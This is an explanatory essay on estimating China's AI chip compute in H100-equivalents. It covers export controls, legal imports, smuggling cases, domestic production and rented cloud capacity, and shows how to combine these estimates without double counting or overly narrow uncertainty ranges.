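# Combining uncertain estimates of a country's AI compute without double counting or false precision

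## What is being added up, and in what unit?

AI chips are specialised processors that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, is the best-known designer, and Huawei is the largest in China. A country's AI compute is the combined capacity of the chips that its companies, universities and agencies can use. Nobody outside a few governments and companies knows that figure for China. Chinese buyers imported some of the chips through ordinary purchases, Chinese firms made others, smugglers brought in more, and foreign data centres rent a good deal of capacity to Chinese customers. Each route leaves different evidence (company accounts, indictments, tender documents), so analysts estimate the routes separately and add the results. But they may count the same chip under two headings, analysts who look independent may have borrowed each other's inputs, and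 the range around the total can be much too narrow if the errors in the parts are linked.

Outsiders want to know how much AI compute China has because arguments about US policy depend on it. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk, warns that without a credible figure, any judgment about American export controls or the size of the American lead is guesswork. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. The figure also matters to the dispute over whether competition with China rules out slowing AI development in the United States. Those who think it does point to how closely Chinese models follow American ones. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from a podcast by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, replies that the United States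 has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power and that China keeps up only with American help.

### The controls that created the components

Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's A100 from its release in 2020 until late 2022, and ChinaTalk estimates that they bought about 198,000. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chips according to their arithmetic performance and their network bandwidth, the speed at which chips pass data to one another. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. These roughly matched the arithmetic performance of the A100 and the newer H100, respectively, but had slower links. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a BIS rule issued in October 2023 and effective that November, blocked sales of both.

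Nvidia's next design for China was the H20, which had far less arithmetic throughput but generous memory bandwidth. The October 2023 rule also made smuggling profitable. While the H800 was legal, Chinese buyers had little reason to pay a premium for a smuggled H100, so ChinaTalk starts its count of smuggled chips in 2024. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20 as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, reports in its study of smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (2026), that Washington lifted the restriction in July 2025 and that China then restricted H20 imports itself.

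Something similar happened with the H200, a much stronger chip. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for it from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. But Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reported that late in 2026 China was in effect blocking H200 imports, and that a large number of the chips were said to be in Hong Kong. A licence therefore doesn't guarantee that a chip reaches a Chinese data centre, so a count of licences would not measure legal imports.

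Throughout this period, a Chinese company could generally rent restricted chips in a country such as Malaysia through a cloud provider, because the rules governed where chips physically went. That changed on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for chips bound for any data centre worldwide that gives companies with headquarters or parents in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this threshold equals the peak output of about 750 H100s. Estimates of rented compute from before that date do not reflect this rule.

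### The H100-equivalent

A bare count of chips says little, because an H20 and a B200 (from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's) differ in arithmetic by a factor of more than fifteen. Analysts therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents, or H100e. The definition in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which ChinaTalk also uses, is

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100).

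"8-bit" refers to a low-precision number format common in AI work. For chips that do not support it, Epoch uses 16-bit performance.

For example, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought 1,495,352 H20s before the April 2025 restriction. An H20's peak 8-bit arithmetic speed is about 0.1496 times an H100's, so those chips add up to about 224,000 H100e. On the same scale, an A100 counts as about 0.32, Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.77 and a B200 as about 2.5. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (updated November 2026) puts a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e, with 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment.

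The conversion counts only peak arithmetic, leaving out memory capacity, memory bandwidth, networking and software. The H20 shows how much these can matter. During inference, when a model answers a user, it produces text a piece at a time, and the chip has to fetch large amounts of data from memory for each piece, so memory speed is often the bottleneck. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic performance but left it plenty of memory bandwidth, so ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at inference, even though the conversion counts it as 15% of one. If ChinaTalk is right, the same purchases are equivalent to 224,000 H100s for training and something like 1.5 million for inference.

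The H100-equivalent (H100e) also leaves out networking. ChinaTalk converts 116,423 H800s into exactly 116,423 H100e, even though slower links are the only difference between the H800 and the H100. Poor software probably also reduces the performance of Chinese-designed chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their programming tools as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, so an Ascend 910C may well deliver less than the 0.77 H100e assigned to it.

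Epoch published an alternative in November 2026, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips but still not software. The choice of measure makes a large difference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, over a year, capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks) grew 4.6 times by the index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that, by the index, a GB300, one of the newest Blackwell chips, has 8 times the inference capacity of an H200, a far bigger gap than their 8-bit ratings show. However, when Epoch checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half of the calculated throughput.

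The unit therefore distorts some components of the Chinese sum more than others. H100e probably understates how useful legal imports are for inference, because nearly half of them are H20s. It also undervalues the Blackwell chips that reach Chinese users through smuggling and rental, and it overvalues domestic production. Later sums in H100e contain the same distortions, and a wider range around the chip counts does not correct them.

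### Which chips count

A stock is what exists on a given date, and a flow is what a country gains or loses over a period. News reports often give flows, often counted in chips. According to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026), the market-research firm IDC counted 2.008 million AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, including 678,000 from Nvidia and 572,000 from Huawei. Adding this flow to a stock for the end of 2025 would require converting both to a common unit, but IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it had counted. The 678,000 Nvidia chips would equal about 101,000 H100e if all were H20s, or 678,000 H100e if all were H200s, which match the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic.

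Published estimates of chip stocks are mostly running totals of past inflows. ChinaTalk does not deduct chips that have burnt out. Epoch counts chips from the date a vendor books the revenue, but they can take weeks or months after delivery to start running in a data centre. Both methods somewhat overstate the stock of working chips.

The *in-country total* covers all working AI chips physically inside China, however they got there. The *access total* adds the chips abroad that Chinese organisations own or rent. Epoch's ownership data use a third definition. They count chips sold to mainland Chinese companies through official channels, list smuggled chips separately, and leave out rented ones.

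"How much compute does China have?" gets a different answer under each:

- **Official purchases and domestic chips.** Just over 5% of the world's cumulative AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). With a world total of about 20 million H100e, that is a little over 1 million.
- **In-country total.** About 1.8 million H100e, from ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production.
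- **Access total.** About 2.8 million H100e, again from ChinaTalk, or 14% of the same world total.

These figures do not contradict each other. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a later estimate, from October 2026, which counts compute by location and draws on customs records. It reports that since 2022 about 10% of AI compute has ended up in China, including China's own production, and 72% in the United States. That is about a sevenfold American advantage, compared with 80,000 Hours' sixteenfold figure. Part of the difference may come from counting by location rather than by owner, since American companies also run data centres abroad.

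The right total depends on the question. The in-country total measures the compute Chinese customers would still have if foreign clouds shut them out tomorrow. The access total is closer to what Chinese developers can train and run this year, though it includes rented chips that American customers could presumably rent too.

### Medians, intervals and simulated draws

Analysts usually state each component as a median and a 90% interval. The analyst believes the true value is equally likely to be above or below the median, and has a 90% chance of being inside the interval, with a 5% chance of being above it and a 5% chance of being below it. The quality of the interval depends on the assumptions behind it.

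Many of the inputs are known only to within a factor, as in "about 2,000, give or take a factor of two". The lognormal distribution suits such quantities. The logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows a bell curve, so the quantity itself never goes below zero and has a long tail to the right. Half the median and twice the median are equally far from the median on a log scale, so the median is the geometric mean of the interval's ends (the square root of their product).

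Suppose a Chinese company rents capacity at foreign sites. The analyst's 90% intervals are 10 to 40 for the number of sites and 1,000 to 4,000 H100e for their average size. The analyst treats both as lognormal, with medians of 20 and 2,000. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each input, say 14 sites and 3,100 H100e per site, and multiplies them to get 43,400 H100e. It repeats this 200,000 times, the number ChinaTalk used for its smuggling estimate, and the analyst sorts the results. The median is about 40,000. The values 10,000 places from the bottom and from the top mark the 90% interval, about 15,000 to 107,000. The mean is higher than the median, at about 48,000, because the distribution has a long right tail.

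Multiplying the two low ends and then the two high ends would have given 10,000 to 160,000. The simulated interval is narrower because few rounds draw a very low value for both inputs. That holds only if the inputs are independent. If companies that rent at many sites also rent at bigger ones, the interval should be closer to the wide version, and the simulation's output won't show that the analyst left out this link.

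### ChinaTalk's estimate

ChinaTalk's estimate is a useful example because it covers all four components. It dates from April 2026, although Epoch's smuggling report gives the year as 2025, and it includes smuggling for the whole of 2025.

| Component | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Largest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | H20s, about 224,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 2025 arrivals, about 312,000 |
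| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Huawei's Ascend chips, about 701,000 |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Data centres in Southeast Asia |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 to 4.8 million** | |

The quality of the evidence varies widely between rows. Legal imports and domestic production rest largely on company reports and market data, while the other two rows come from Monte Carlo simulations whose inputs involve a good deal of guesswork. The intervals reflect this difference, with the high end about 1.4 times the low end for legal imports and nearly seven times for smuggled chips. Domestic production is the only row whose interval extends further below the median than above it, so a lognormal distribution would have the wrong shape for it. The data also end at different dates, and the counts for a few small Chinese chipmakers stop around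 mid-2025.

ChinaTalk's text is more cautious than the bottom row of its table, which gives a total of 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk is confident that the total is correct to within an order of magnitude and would be "shocked" if it were far more accurate than that, yet the top of that range is less than three times the bottom. The range is also nearly what one gets by adding the four low ends and then the four high ends, which amounts to assuming that all four estimates are too low together or too high together.

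## Where do the categories overlap, and how can each chip be counted once?

ChinaTalk's four components describe different attributes of a chip, so the same chip can qualify for more than one. "Legal imports" and "smuggled chips" describe how a chip reached China, "domestic production" describes who made it, and "remote access" describes where it is and who uses it. If a Singapore cloud company buys an Nvidia chip, rents it to a Chinese customer and later ships it to Shanghai, an analyst could count it under both remote access and smuggling.

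A chip's owner can also differ from its user. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) covers who owns the world's AI chips, while its *Data on AI Chip Users* (2026) covers how much compute the leading developers use. A chip that Microsoft owns and OpenAI rents belongs in both datasets, so adding their totals would count it twice. Chips can also be counted twice when they are rented more than once. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft gets some of its compute from neoclouds (smaller, AI-focused cloud companies) and rents it on to its own customers. Adding up the capacity that each cloud company offers would count those chips once for the neocloud and once for Microsoft.

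### A ledger with one cell per chip

An analyst can avoid most of these overlaps by picking a date and sorting every chip by where it was on that date. The analyst can then sort chips inside China by how they got there, and chips abroad by who owns them and who rents them.

| Location | Other attributes | Cell | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Chinese design | Domestic production | Both totals |
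| China | Foreign design, lawful import | Legal imports | Both totals |
| China | Foreign design, import in breach of export controls | Smuggled chips | Both totals |
| Abroad | Chinese owner | Chinese-owned abroad | Access total only |
| Abroad | Foreign owner, Chinese organisation rents it | Rented cloud | Access total only |
| Abroad | Anything else | Not counted | Neither |

Location comes first because a chip can be in only one place at a time and its location decides whether it belongs in the in-country total. The "Chinese-owned abroad" and "rented cloud" cells together correspond to ChinaTalk's remote access category, which included both clusters that Chinese companies built abroad and capacity in other companies' data centres. According to Epoch AI, Huawei puts stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory into some of its processors, but the ledger lists only finished chips, so that memory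 gets no separate entry.

Suppose a Chinese company buys H20s and installs them in its own data centre in Malaysia. These chips belong under "Chinese-owned abroad", even if the seller broke export rules in supplying the site, because they never entered China. ChinaTalk's method could count them twice, as legal imports and as remote access. Its figure for legal imports is based on sales to Chinese customers, which don't show where the chips were installed, and its figure for remote access includes Chinese companies' clusters in Southeast Asia. This overlap is probably small, since Epoch thinks that most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China.

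The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's remote-access figure is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that involves ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Oracle, an American cloud company. ChinaTalk lists it among clusters built by Chinese entities. If Oracle owns the chips, they belong under "rented cloud" in the ledger instead, but the access total stays the same. In a simpler case, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was remotely using around 2,300 advanced chips. If a foreign company owns them, they are rented cloud.

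A smuggled chip that a Chinese cloud company rents to customers inside China is counted under "smuggled chips", whoever uses it. An analyst could count it again in the rented-cloud cell by estimating rentals from the customers' side, for example from tender documents or from what Chinese developers spend on renting GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI). Some of that spending goes to data centres in China, so the analyst has to remove domestic rentals before adding the rest to the in-country total.

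A chip that a foreign cloud company bought and then diverted is harder to categorize. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* relays a Bloomberg investigation of Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore company that was an official Nvidia partner. Aperia bought 22 Dell servers with H800 chips, and the servers ended up with a company in Shanghai. Aperia denies wrongdoing. In the ledger, these chips move from the Singapore cloud's stock to a cell inside China. The choice of cell depends on when they crossed the border, since H800 exports to China were legal until November 2023.

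The Aperia servers may also be in the legal-import figures already, because Epoch infers that Chinese companies bought the vast majority of H800s. An H800 that went through Singapore could be among the 116,000 that ChinaTalk lists as legal purchases. In the worst case, an analyst would count the same servers three times, as legal imports, smuggled chips and rented cloud.

Serial numbers can settle such cases, although outsiders rarely have them. Bloomberg used them to identify a system of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that assembled it, then traced it to a late-2025 shipment to a Malaysian customer, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The system belongs under "smuggled chips" in a count for November 2026. In a count for the end of 2025, it might still belong in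 Malaysia, because Gigabyte doesn't know when or how it moved. An analyst who combined the cloud component from the earlier date with the smuggling component from the later one would count the system twice, even if both components were correct.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, shows how large such an overlap can be. Epoch AI quotes Bloomberg's finding that the company had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, containing at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed-owned servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000 GPUs, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Thairath Online, also drawing on Bloomberg, reports that the import figures come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data and that more than half of the chips were Blackwells.

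An estimate of rented cloud compute could reasonably start from all 136,000 GPUs that Megaspeed imported, since the company's business is renting out chips and its main customer is Chinese. *MegaSpeed*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, identifies that customer as Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company. An estimate of smuggling could just as reasonably start from the 50,000 of those GPUs that are missing, as Epoch's does. Epoch assumes that 80% of the missing GPUs were B200s, which makes them worth about 111,000 H100e. Adding the two estimates would count the missing GPUs twice, giving a total of 186,000.

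The error is larger in H100e, because the missing chips seem to be newer than the rest. Suppose 55% of Megaspeed's imports were B200s, worth 2.5 H100e each, and the others were worth one each. The imports would then total about 248,000 H100e. Adding 111,000 for the missing chips raises the total to 359,000, which is 45% too high.

The ledger avoids this by moving the diverted chips from one cell to another. In each round of a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst draws a number of diverted chips, D, and enters

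smuggled chips = D, and rented cloud = 136,000 − D.

Epoch's model lets D range from 0 to 50,000. If D is 20,000 in one round, 116,000 chips remain in the rented-cloud cell, and the two cells still add up to 136,000. So the dispute over diversion doesn't affect the access total, as long as Chinese customers rent all the chips that stayed abroad. It does affect the in-country total, which could be up to 111,000 H100e higher or lower depending on how many chips were diverted.

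This simple version leaves out some possibilities. A missing chip may have arrived after Nvidia's inspection, be in a warehouse, or have gone to a buyer in a third country. Megaspeed may also rent part of its capacity to non-Chinese customers. A fuller model would let some of the 136,000 fall under "not counted", so the access total would no longer be fixed.

The evidence on D is still thin. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its internal review had found no diversion. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left his country, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports. The US government confirmed on 16 November 2026 that it was investigating but had announced no charges, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. The government blacklisted Megaspeed later that month because of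 the risk of diversion. The Shanghai data centre where Bloomberg found the Gigabyte system has links to Megaspeed's founder, which is some evidence that D is above zero. But that system holds only 72 of the 50,000 chips, and Gigabyte would not say whether Megaspeed was its customer. Epoch's range of 0 to 50,000 still seems about right.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census that gave a date, location and serial number for each chip would let an analyst replace most of the range for D with a count.

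Megaspeed's ownership is also in dispute. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and corporate records, concluded that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports that Nvidia has said the company has no Chinese shareholders. If C4ADS' suspicion is right, the chips abroad move from "rented cloud" to "Chinese-owned abroad", and neither total changes.

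A later import figure could also be double counted. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers imports after Nvidia cut the company off in June 2025. The $4.6 billion figure runs to November 2025, so the two may both include up to five months of the same shipments. At Megaspeed's earlier average of about $34,000 per GPU, $787 million would buy roughly 23,000 GPUs. Unless the shipment dates are available, an analyst updating the count should add between zero and 23,000 GPUs.

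ChinaTalk's own total may contain the Megaspeed overlap, but its article never names the company and doesn't settle the question. Its remote-access simulation includes Alibaba's projects throughout Southeast Asia, which could well cover the chips that Alibaba rents from Megaspeed. The simulation also applies a multiplier for undiscovered compute, which could cover them too. Readers can check for a Megaspeed entry in the spreadsheet of projects that ChinaTalk published with its code.

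For its estimate of smuggled chips, ChinaTalk cites a think tank's estimate for 2024, the Financial Times' reporting and the Supermicro case, but not Megaspeed, so its published sum may contain little or no double counting of these chips. The risk grows if someone replaces ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e of smuggled chips with Epoch's 660,000, which does rely on Megaspeed, and leaves the remote-access row unchanged.

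### Taking chips away from their previous owner

Epoch made a subtraction error of its own in its data on chip owners. Those data list the largest owners by name and put the remaining chips under "Other", which is a remainder:

Other = all chips sold − chips of the named owners.

Until 15 April 2026, Epoch AI's ownership data counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other". This inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or around 5%. According to Epoch AI's changelog, the correction brought the ownership data into line with its separate data on chip sales. Anyone who divides a total among owners can check for the same error by comparing the sum of the owners' chips with the number sold, since the two must match.

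The error affected comparisons with the rest of the world but not the estimate of China's chips. Under ChinaTalk's estimate, for instance, China's share of the world total would have been 13.3% instead of 14%.

On 30 April 2026 Epoch added smuggled chips to its ownership data as a separate category, which users have to switch on. Each chip had a first buyer outside China's official channels, such as a neocloud or a shell company, and Epoch's method would normally have counted it under that buyer or under "Other". If Epoch did not remove the smuggled chips from those categories, the world total with the new category switched on is too high by about 660,000 H100e, or roughly 3%. The changelog entry mentions only the addition, so it is worth comparing that total with Epoch's sales data before using it as a denominator.

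Failing to subtract smuggled chips matters more when an analyst uses the remaining chips to estimate something else. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) used Epoch's ownership data to set an upper limit on China's rented compute. She started with about 20 million H100e and subtracted sales to China, sales to companies without a cloud business, and the compute American AI developers use. This left about 9 million H100e that Chinese companies could in principle rent. A smuggled chip isn't recorded as a sale to China, so it stays in that pool unless the analyst removes it separately, even though it may already be in China. King's upper limit is so far above any plausible amount of Chinese rental that subtracting 660,000 for smuggled chips would hardly affect it, but a tighter estimate from the same data would need the subtraction.

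### Dies, chips and servers

Double counting can also happen when a source counts dies instead of whole chips. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a Blackwell GPU is a package of two dies that work as one chip. Nvidia's figure of "6 million Blackwell GPUs" counted each die as a GPU, so it referred to 3 million packages. The usual conversion of 2.5 H100e for a B200 is for the whole package, so applying it to 6 million dies gives 15 million H100e instead of 7.5 million. The difference is more than a third of the estimated world total.

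Chinese production figures carry the same risk of double counting. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts Huawei's output in dies. Each Ascend 910C contains two dies, so a million dies would make at most 500,000 chips, and fewer if Huawei lacks the memory to finish them all.

When a source doesn't say whether it counts packages or dies, the price per unit offers a rough check. Megaspeed's $4.6 billion for 136,000 GPUs works out to about $34,000 each. Epoch's figures for the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion for about 80,000 chips, give about $31,000 each. The similar prices suggest that both counts refer to packages. If the Megaspeed count were in dies, there would be 20,000 missing B200s instead of 40,000, and the missing compute would fall from 111,000 H100e to about 60,000.

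Servers can also pass through several companies. Singapore prosecutors allege that two firms bought 917 servers from Aperia's parent group between May 2024 and February 2025. Adding these to the group's own purchases would count the same servers twice. It is safest to count servers at one point in the chain, preferably the last one for which there is evidence.

### When the overlap is uncertain

Often an analyst has two finished estimates and no way to sort the chips behind them into cells. The sum is then

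total = A + B − O,

where A and B are the two estimates and O is the compute that both include. O can't be below zero, and it can't be larger than the smaller of A and B. In the Megaspeed example it reaches that upper limit, because every missing chip was also an import. A is 248,000 H100e, B and O are both 111,000, and the total is 248,000.

The overlap is less clear between ChinaTalk's estimate of remote access, 1.03 million H100e, and Epoch's estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100e. The limits on O alone allow any combined total from 1.03 million to 1.69 million, the simple sum, so the analyst needs evidence about how many chips the two estimates share.

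Epoch's list of alleged diversions totals about 282,000 H100e, including 111,000 for Megaspeed and 10,000 for Aperia. Both are cloud companies, so an estimate of rented compute might include their chips. The largest case on the list is the 141,000 H100e of Supermicro servers, which went through a company that, according to the indictment, had no capacity to store or use so many. A survey of data centres would probably have missed them. The candidates for overlap are therefore the Megaspeed and Aperia chips, about 43% of the alleged compute. They overlap only if the companies diverted the chips and ChinaTalk counted them as rented cloud. If each condition has an independent 50% chance of being true, the expected overlap is about 11% of the alleged compute.

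The analyst can express this as O = f × (the smaller of A and B) and draw the fraction f at random in each round. A reasonable choice is a triangular distribution that is highest at zero and falls in a straight line to nothing at 0.4. Its median is about 0.12. With A and B fixed at their medians, the results are:

| | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, O | 77,000 | 7,000 to 205,000 |
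| Total, A + B − O | 1.61 million | 1.49 to 1.68 million |

In a real simulation, A and B vary as well. One round might draw 1.4 million for remote access, 350,000 for smuggled chips and 0.1 for f, which gives an overlap of 35,000 and a total of 1.715 million. Another might draw 700,000, 1.2 million and 0.3, which gives an overlap of 210,000 and a total of 1.69 million. Drawing f instead of subtracting a fixed 77,000 makes the overlap scale with the estimates and keeps it within its limits.

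The shape of the distribution is a judgment call, but it makes little difference here. If every value of f between 0 and 0.4 were equally likely, the median total would drop from 1.61 to 1.56 million, whereas Epoch's interval for smuggled chips alone runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The overlap is a fairly small part of the uncertainty, but it is still worth including because O is never negative, so ignoring it can only make the total too high.

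This calculation is weaker where it uses known cases to guess at unknown ones. Both estimates include an allowance for compute that nobody has found, and the two allowances may cover some of the same chips. Using one value of f for both detected and undetected smuggling means assuming that both pass through cloud companies about equally often. Small smugglers who carry a few dozen chips at a time probably don't use cloud companies, which would make the true overlap smaller. But a cloud company with real data centres and real customers may be harder to catch, which would make the overlap larger.

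With three estimates, the analyst subtracts the overlap of each pair and then adds back whatever is in all three:

total = A + B + C − O(AB) − O(AC) − O(BC) + O(ABC).

The last term corrects for chips that appear in all three categories. If the Aperia servers appear under legal imports, smuggled chips and rented cloud, adding the categories counts them three times. Subtracting the three pairwise overlaps removes them three times, so the last term adds them back once. With five or six categories there are too many overlaps to guess, so it's better to sort the chips into the ledger wherever the data allow and use the formula only for the few pairs that remain.

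### Chips that no category covers

The components can also leave chips out. ChinaTalk omits the smallest Chinese chipmakers because they publish no usable specifications. Two of these, Tsingmicro and Sunrise, have each shipped at least 10,000 units. Chips from the other small vendors on ChinaTalk's list are worth between 0.15 and 0.24 H100e each. At that performance, 10,000 chips from each of the two firms would add less than 5,000 H100e, or about half a percent of ChinaTalk's figure for domestic production. Even ten such firms with 50,000 chips each would add about 100,000 H100e.

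Early cut-off dates leave a gap of similar importance. The counts for Iluvatar, Moore Threads and Enflame stop in mid-2025 and total about 28,000 H100e. If these firms sold as much in the second half of 2025 as in all the years before, the counts would miss another 28,000 H100e, or 3% of domestic production.

Older and cheaper Nvidia hardware is harder to bound. ChinaTalk's count of legal imports covers only data-centre chips, starting with the A100. The A100's predecessor, the V100, is equivalent to about 0.06 H100e, so half a million of them would add about 32,000 H100e. Gaming cards could matter more. An RTX 4090 has roughly a third of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, so 200,000 of them would add about 67,000 H100e. These chip counts are placeholders, not estimates. Gaming cards have much less memory and slower connections than data-centre chips, so they are less useful for large models than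 the conversion implies.

These guesses add up to around 130,000 H100e, or 7% of ChinaTalk's in-country total of 1.8 million. An analyst can add them as a separate term with its own wide range. Ignoring both this term and the overlap would make the split between the components wrong, even if the two errors cancelled out in H100e. Most of the missing chips are old or weak and are in China, while the chips at risk of double counting are mostly recent Nvidia models that passed through Southeast Asia.

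Filling gaps in an estimate can also reintroduce double counting. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Most of these don't seem to be on Epoch's list of cases, but Epoch's 660,000 already includes an allowance for unreported smuggling, so adding them to the total would count them twice. They are instead a reason to revise the estimate of how much smuggling goes undetected.

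## How are legal imports, stockpiles and domestic production turned into ranges?

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but not the number of chips it sells in China, so analysts estimate legal imports by working back from money to chips:

chips sold = AI hardware revenue × the chip's share of that revenue ÷ average price per chip.

In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) estimate H20 sales for Epoch's data from Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's "compute" revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025. They assume that 95 to 99% of it came from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. They put the H20's share of hardware revenue at about 13%, because China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. That gives $12.6 to $13.2 billion for H20s. Press reports mostly gave prices between $10,000 and $15,000, with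 a geometric mean of about $12,200, which implies that Nvidia sold roughly 1.06 million H20s.

A simpler version starts from a widely reported figure of $12 billion for H20 sales in 2024:

| Price per H20 | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.2 million | 180,000 |
| $12,200 | 980,000 | 147,000 |
| $15,000 | 800,000 | 120,000 |

Revenue is uncertain too. Suppose its 90% interval is $11 to $14 billion, and the price range above is also a 90% interval. Drawing both at random gives a median of about 1.01 million chips and an interval of 800,000 to 1.28 million. This interval is only slightly wider than the range from price alone, so better evidence on prices would narrow it more than better evidence on revenue.

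The $12 billion figure may also be circular. It comes from a Reuters report that analysts thought Nvidia had shipped about 1 million H20s, for over $12 billion. If they got the revenue by multiplying their chip count by a price of $12,000, dividing it by $12,000 just gives their chip count again. The calculation from Nvidia's accounts avoids this problem, although the 13% share is still an assumption. The evidence for early 2025 is firmer. H20 sales that spring came to $4.6 billion, or about 400,000 chips at $10,000 to $13,000 each. Adding these chips to the 1.06 million gives 1.46 million, close to ChinaTalk's 1.495 million, though the two figures may share sources.

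Estimating the number of chips sold from Nvidia's revenue requires the price Nvidia received. Resellers in China asked between $35,000 and $69,000 for an H800, while You and colleagues think Nvidia charged $25,000 to $35,000. Dividing Nvidia's revenue by a reseller's price could therefore halve the count. A smaller error in the other direction occurs when Nvidia sells complete servers, because dividing revenue that includes other parts by a chip-only price gives too many chips. Such parts made up less than 10% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to an estimate by You and colleagues, who widened their price ranges to allow for them.

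Market-research counts are hard to use as a check. China AI Dispatch's *the harder half* cites IDC's estimate that China bought about 4 million AI accelerator cards in 2025, 55% of them from Nvidia. That would be about 2.2 million Nvidia cards, more than five times the number of H20s sold that spring, after which Washington blocked the H20 for three months. IDC probably counts many cheaper cards that the revenue method leaves out.

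### Huawei's disputed output

Huawei doesn't publish its sales of AI chips, so estimates of its output come from outside analysts. Its two main AI chips in 2025 were the Ascend 910B and the more powerful 910C. The table shows the counts that You and colleagues collected for that year, including one from the research firm Bernstein, along with their own best estimate. The last column converts the counts to H100e, using their rates of roughly 0.35 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

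| Source | 910B | 910C | Total | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 555,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | 300,000 | not given | 230,000 for the 910C alone |
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 | 70,000 to 154,000 |
| You and colleagues | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

SemiAnalysis's chip count is 15% higher than Bernstein's but represents 42% more compute, measured in H100e, because more of the chips are 910Cs.

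The Commerce Department's figure is a quarter of SemiAnalysis's, but both could be right if they count different chips. You et al. suggest that the Commerce figure may cover only chips that Chinese companies made entirely within China. That would leave out most of Huawei's output, because Huawei had been getting logic dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and memory from South Korea.

This explanation isn't certain, and a strict version of it doesn't fit well, because in 2025 Chinese firms made very little of the memory these chips need, probably too little for 200,000 chips. Commerce may have meant chips with Chinese-made logic dies, wherever their memory was made. Or it may have underestimated Huawei, as SemiAnalysis believes.

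An estimate of China's compute needs to include all Ascend chips, wherever their parts came from. If an analyst used 200,000 and 805,000 as the ends of a lognormal interval, the median would be about 400,000 chips, far fewer than either SemiAnalysis or Bernstein counted. It's better to leave the Commerce figure out of the range, or to give it a small weight in case Commerce did mean all Ascends.

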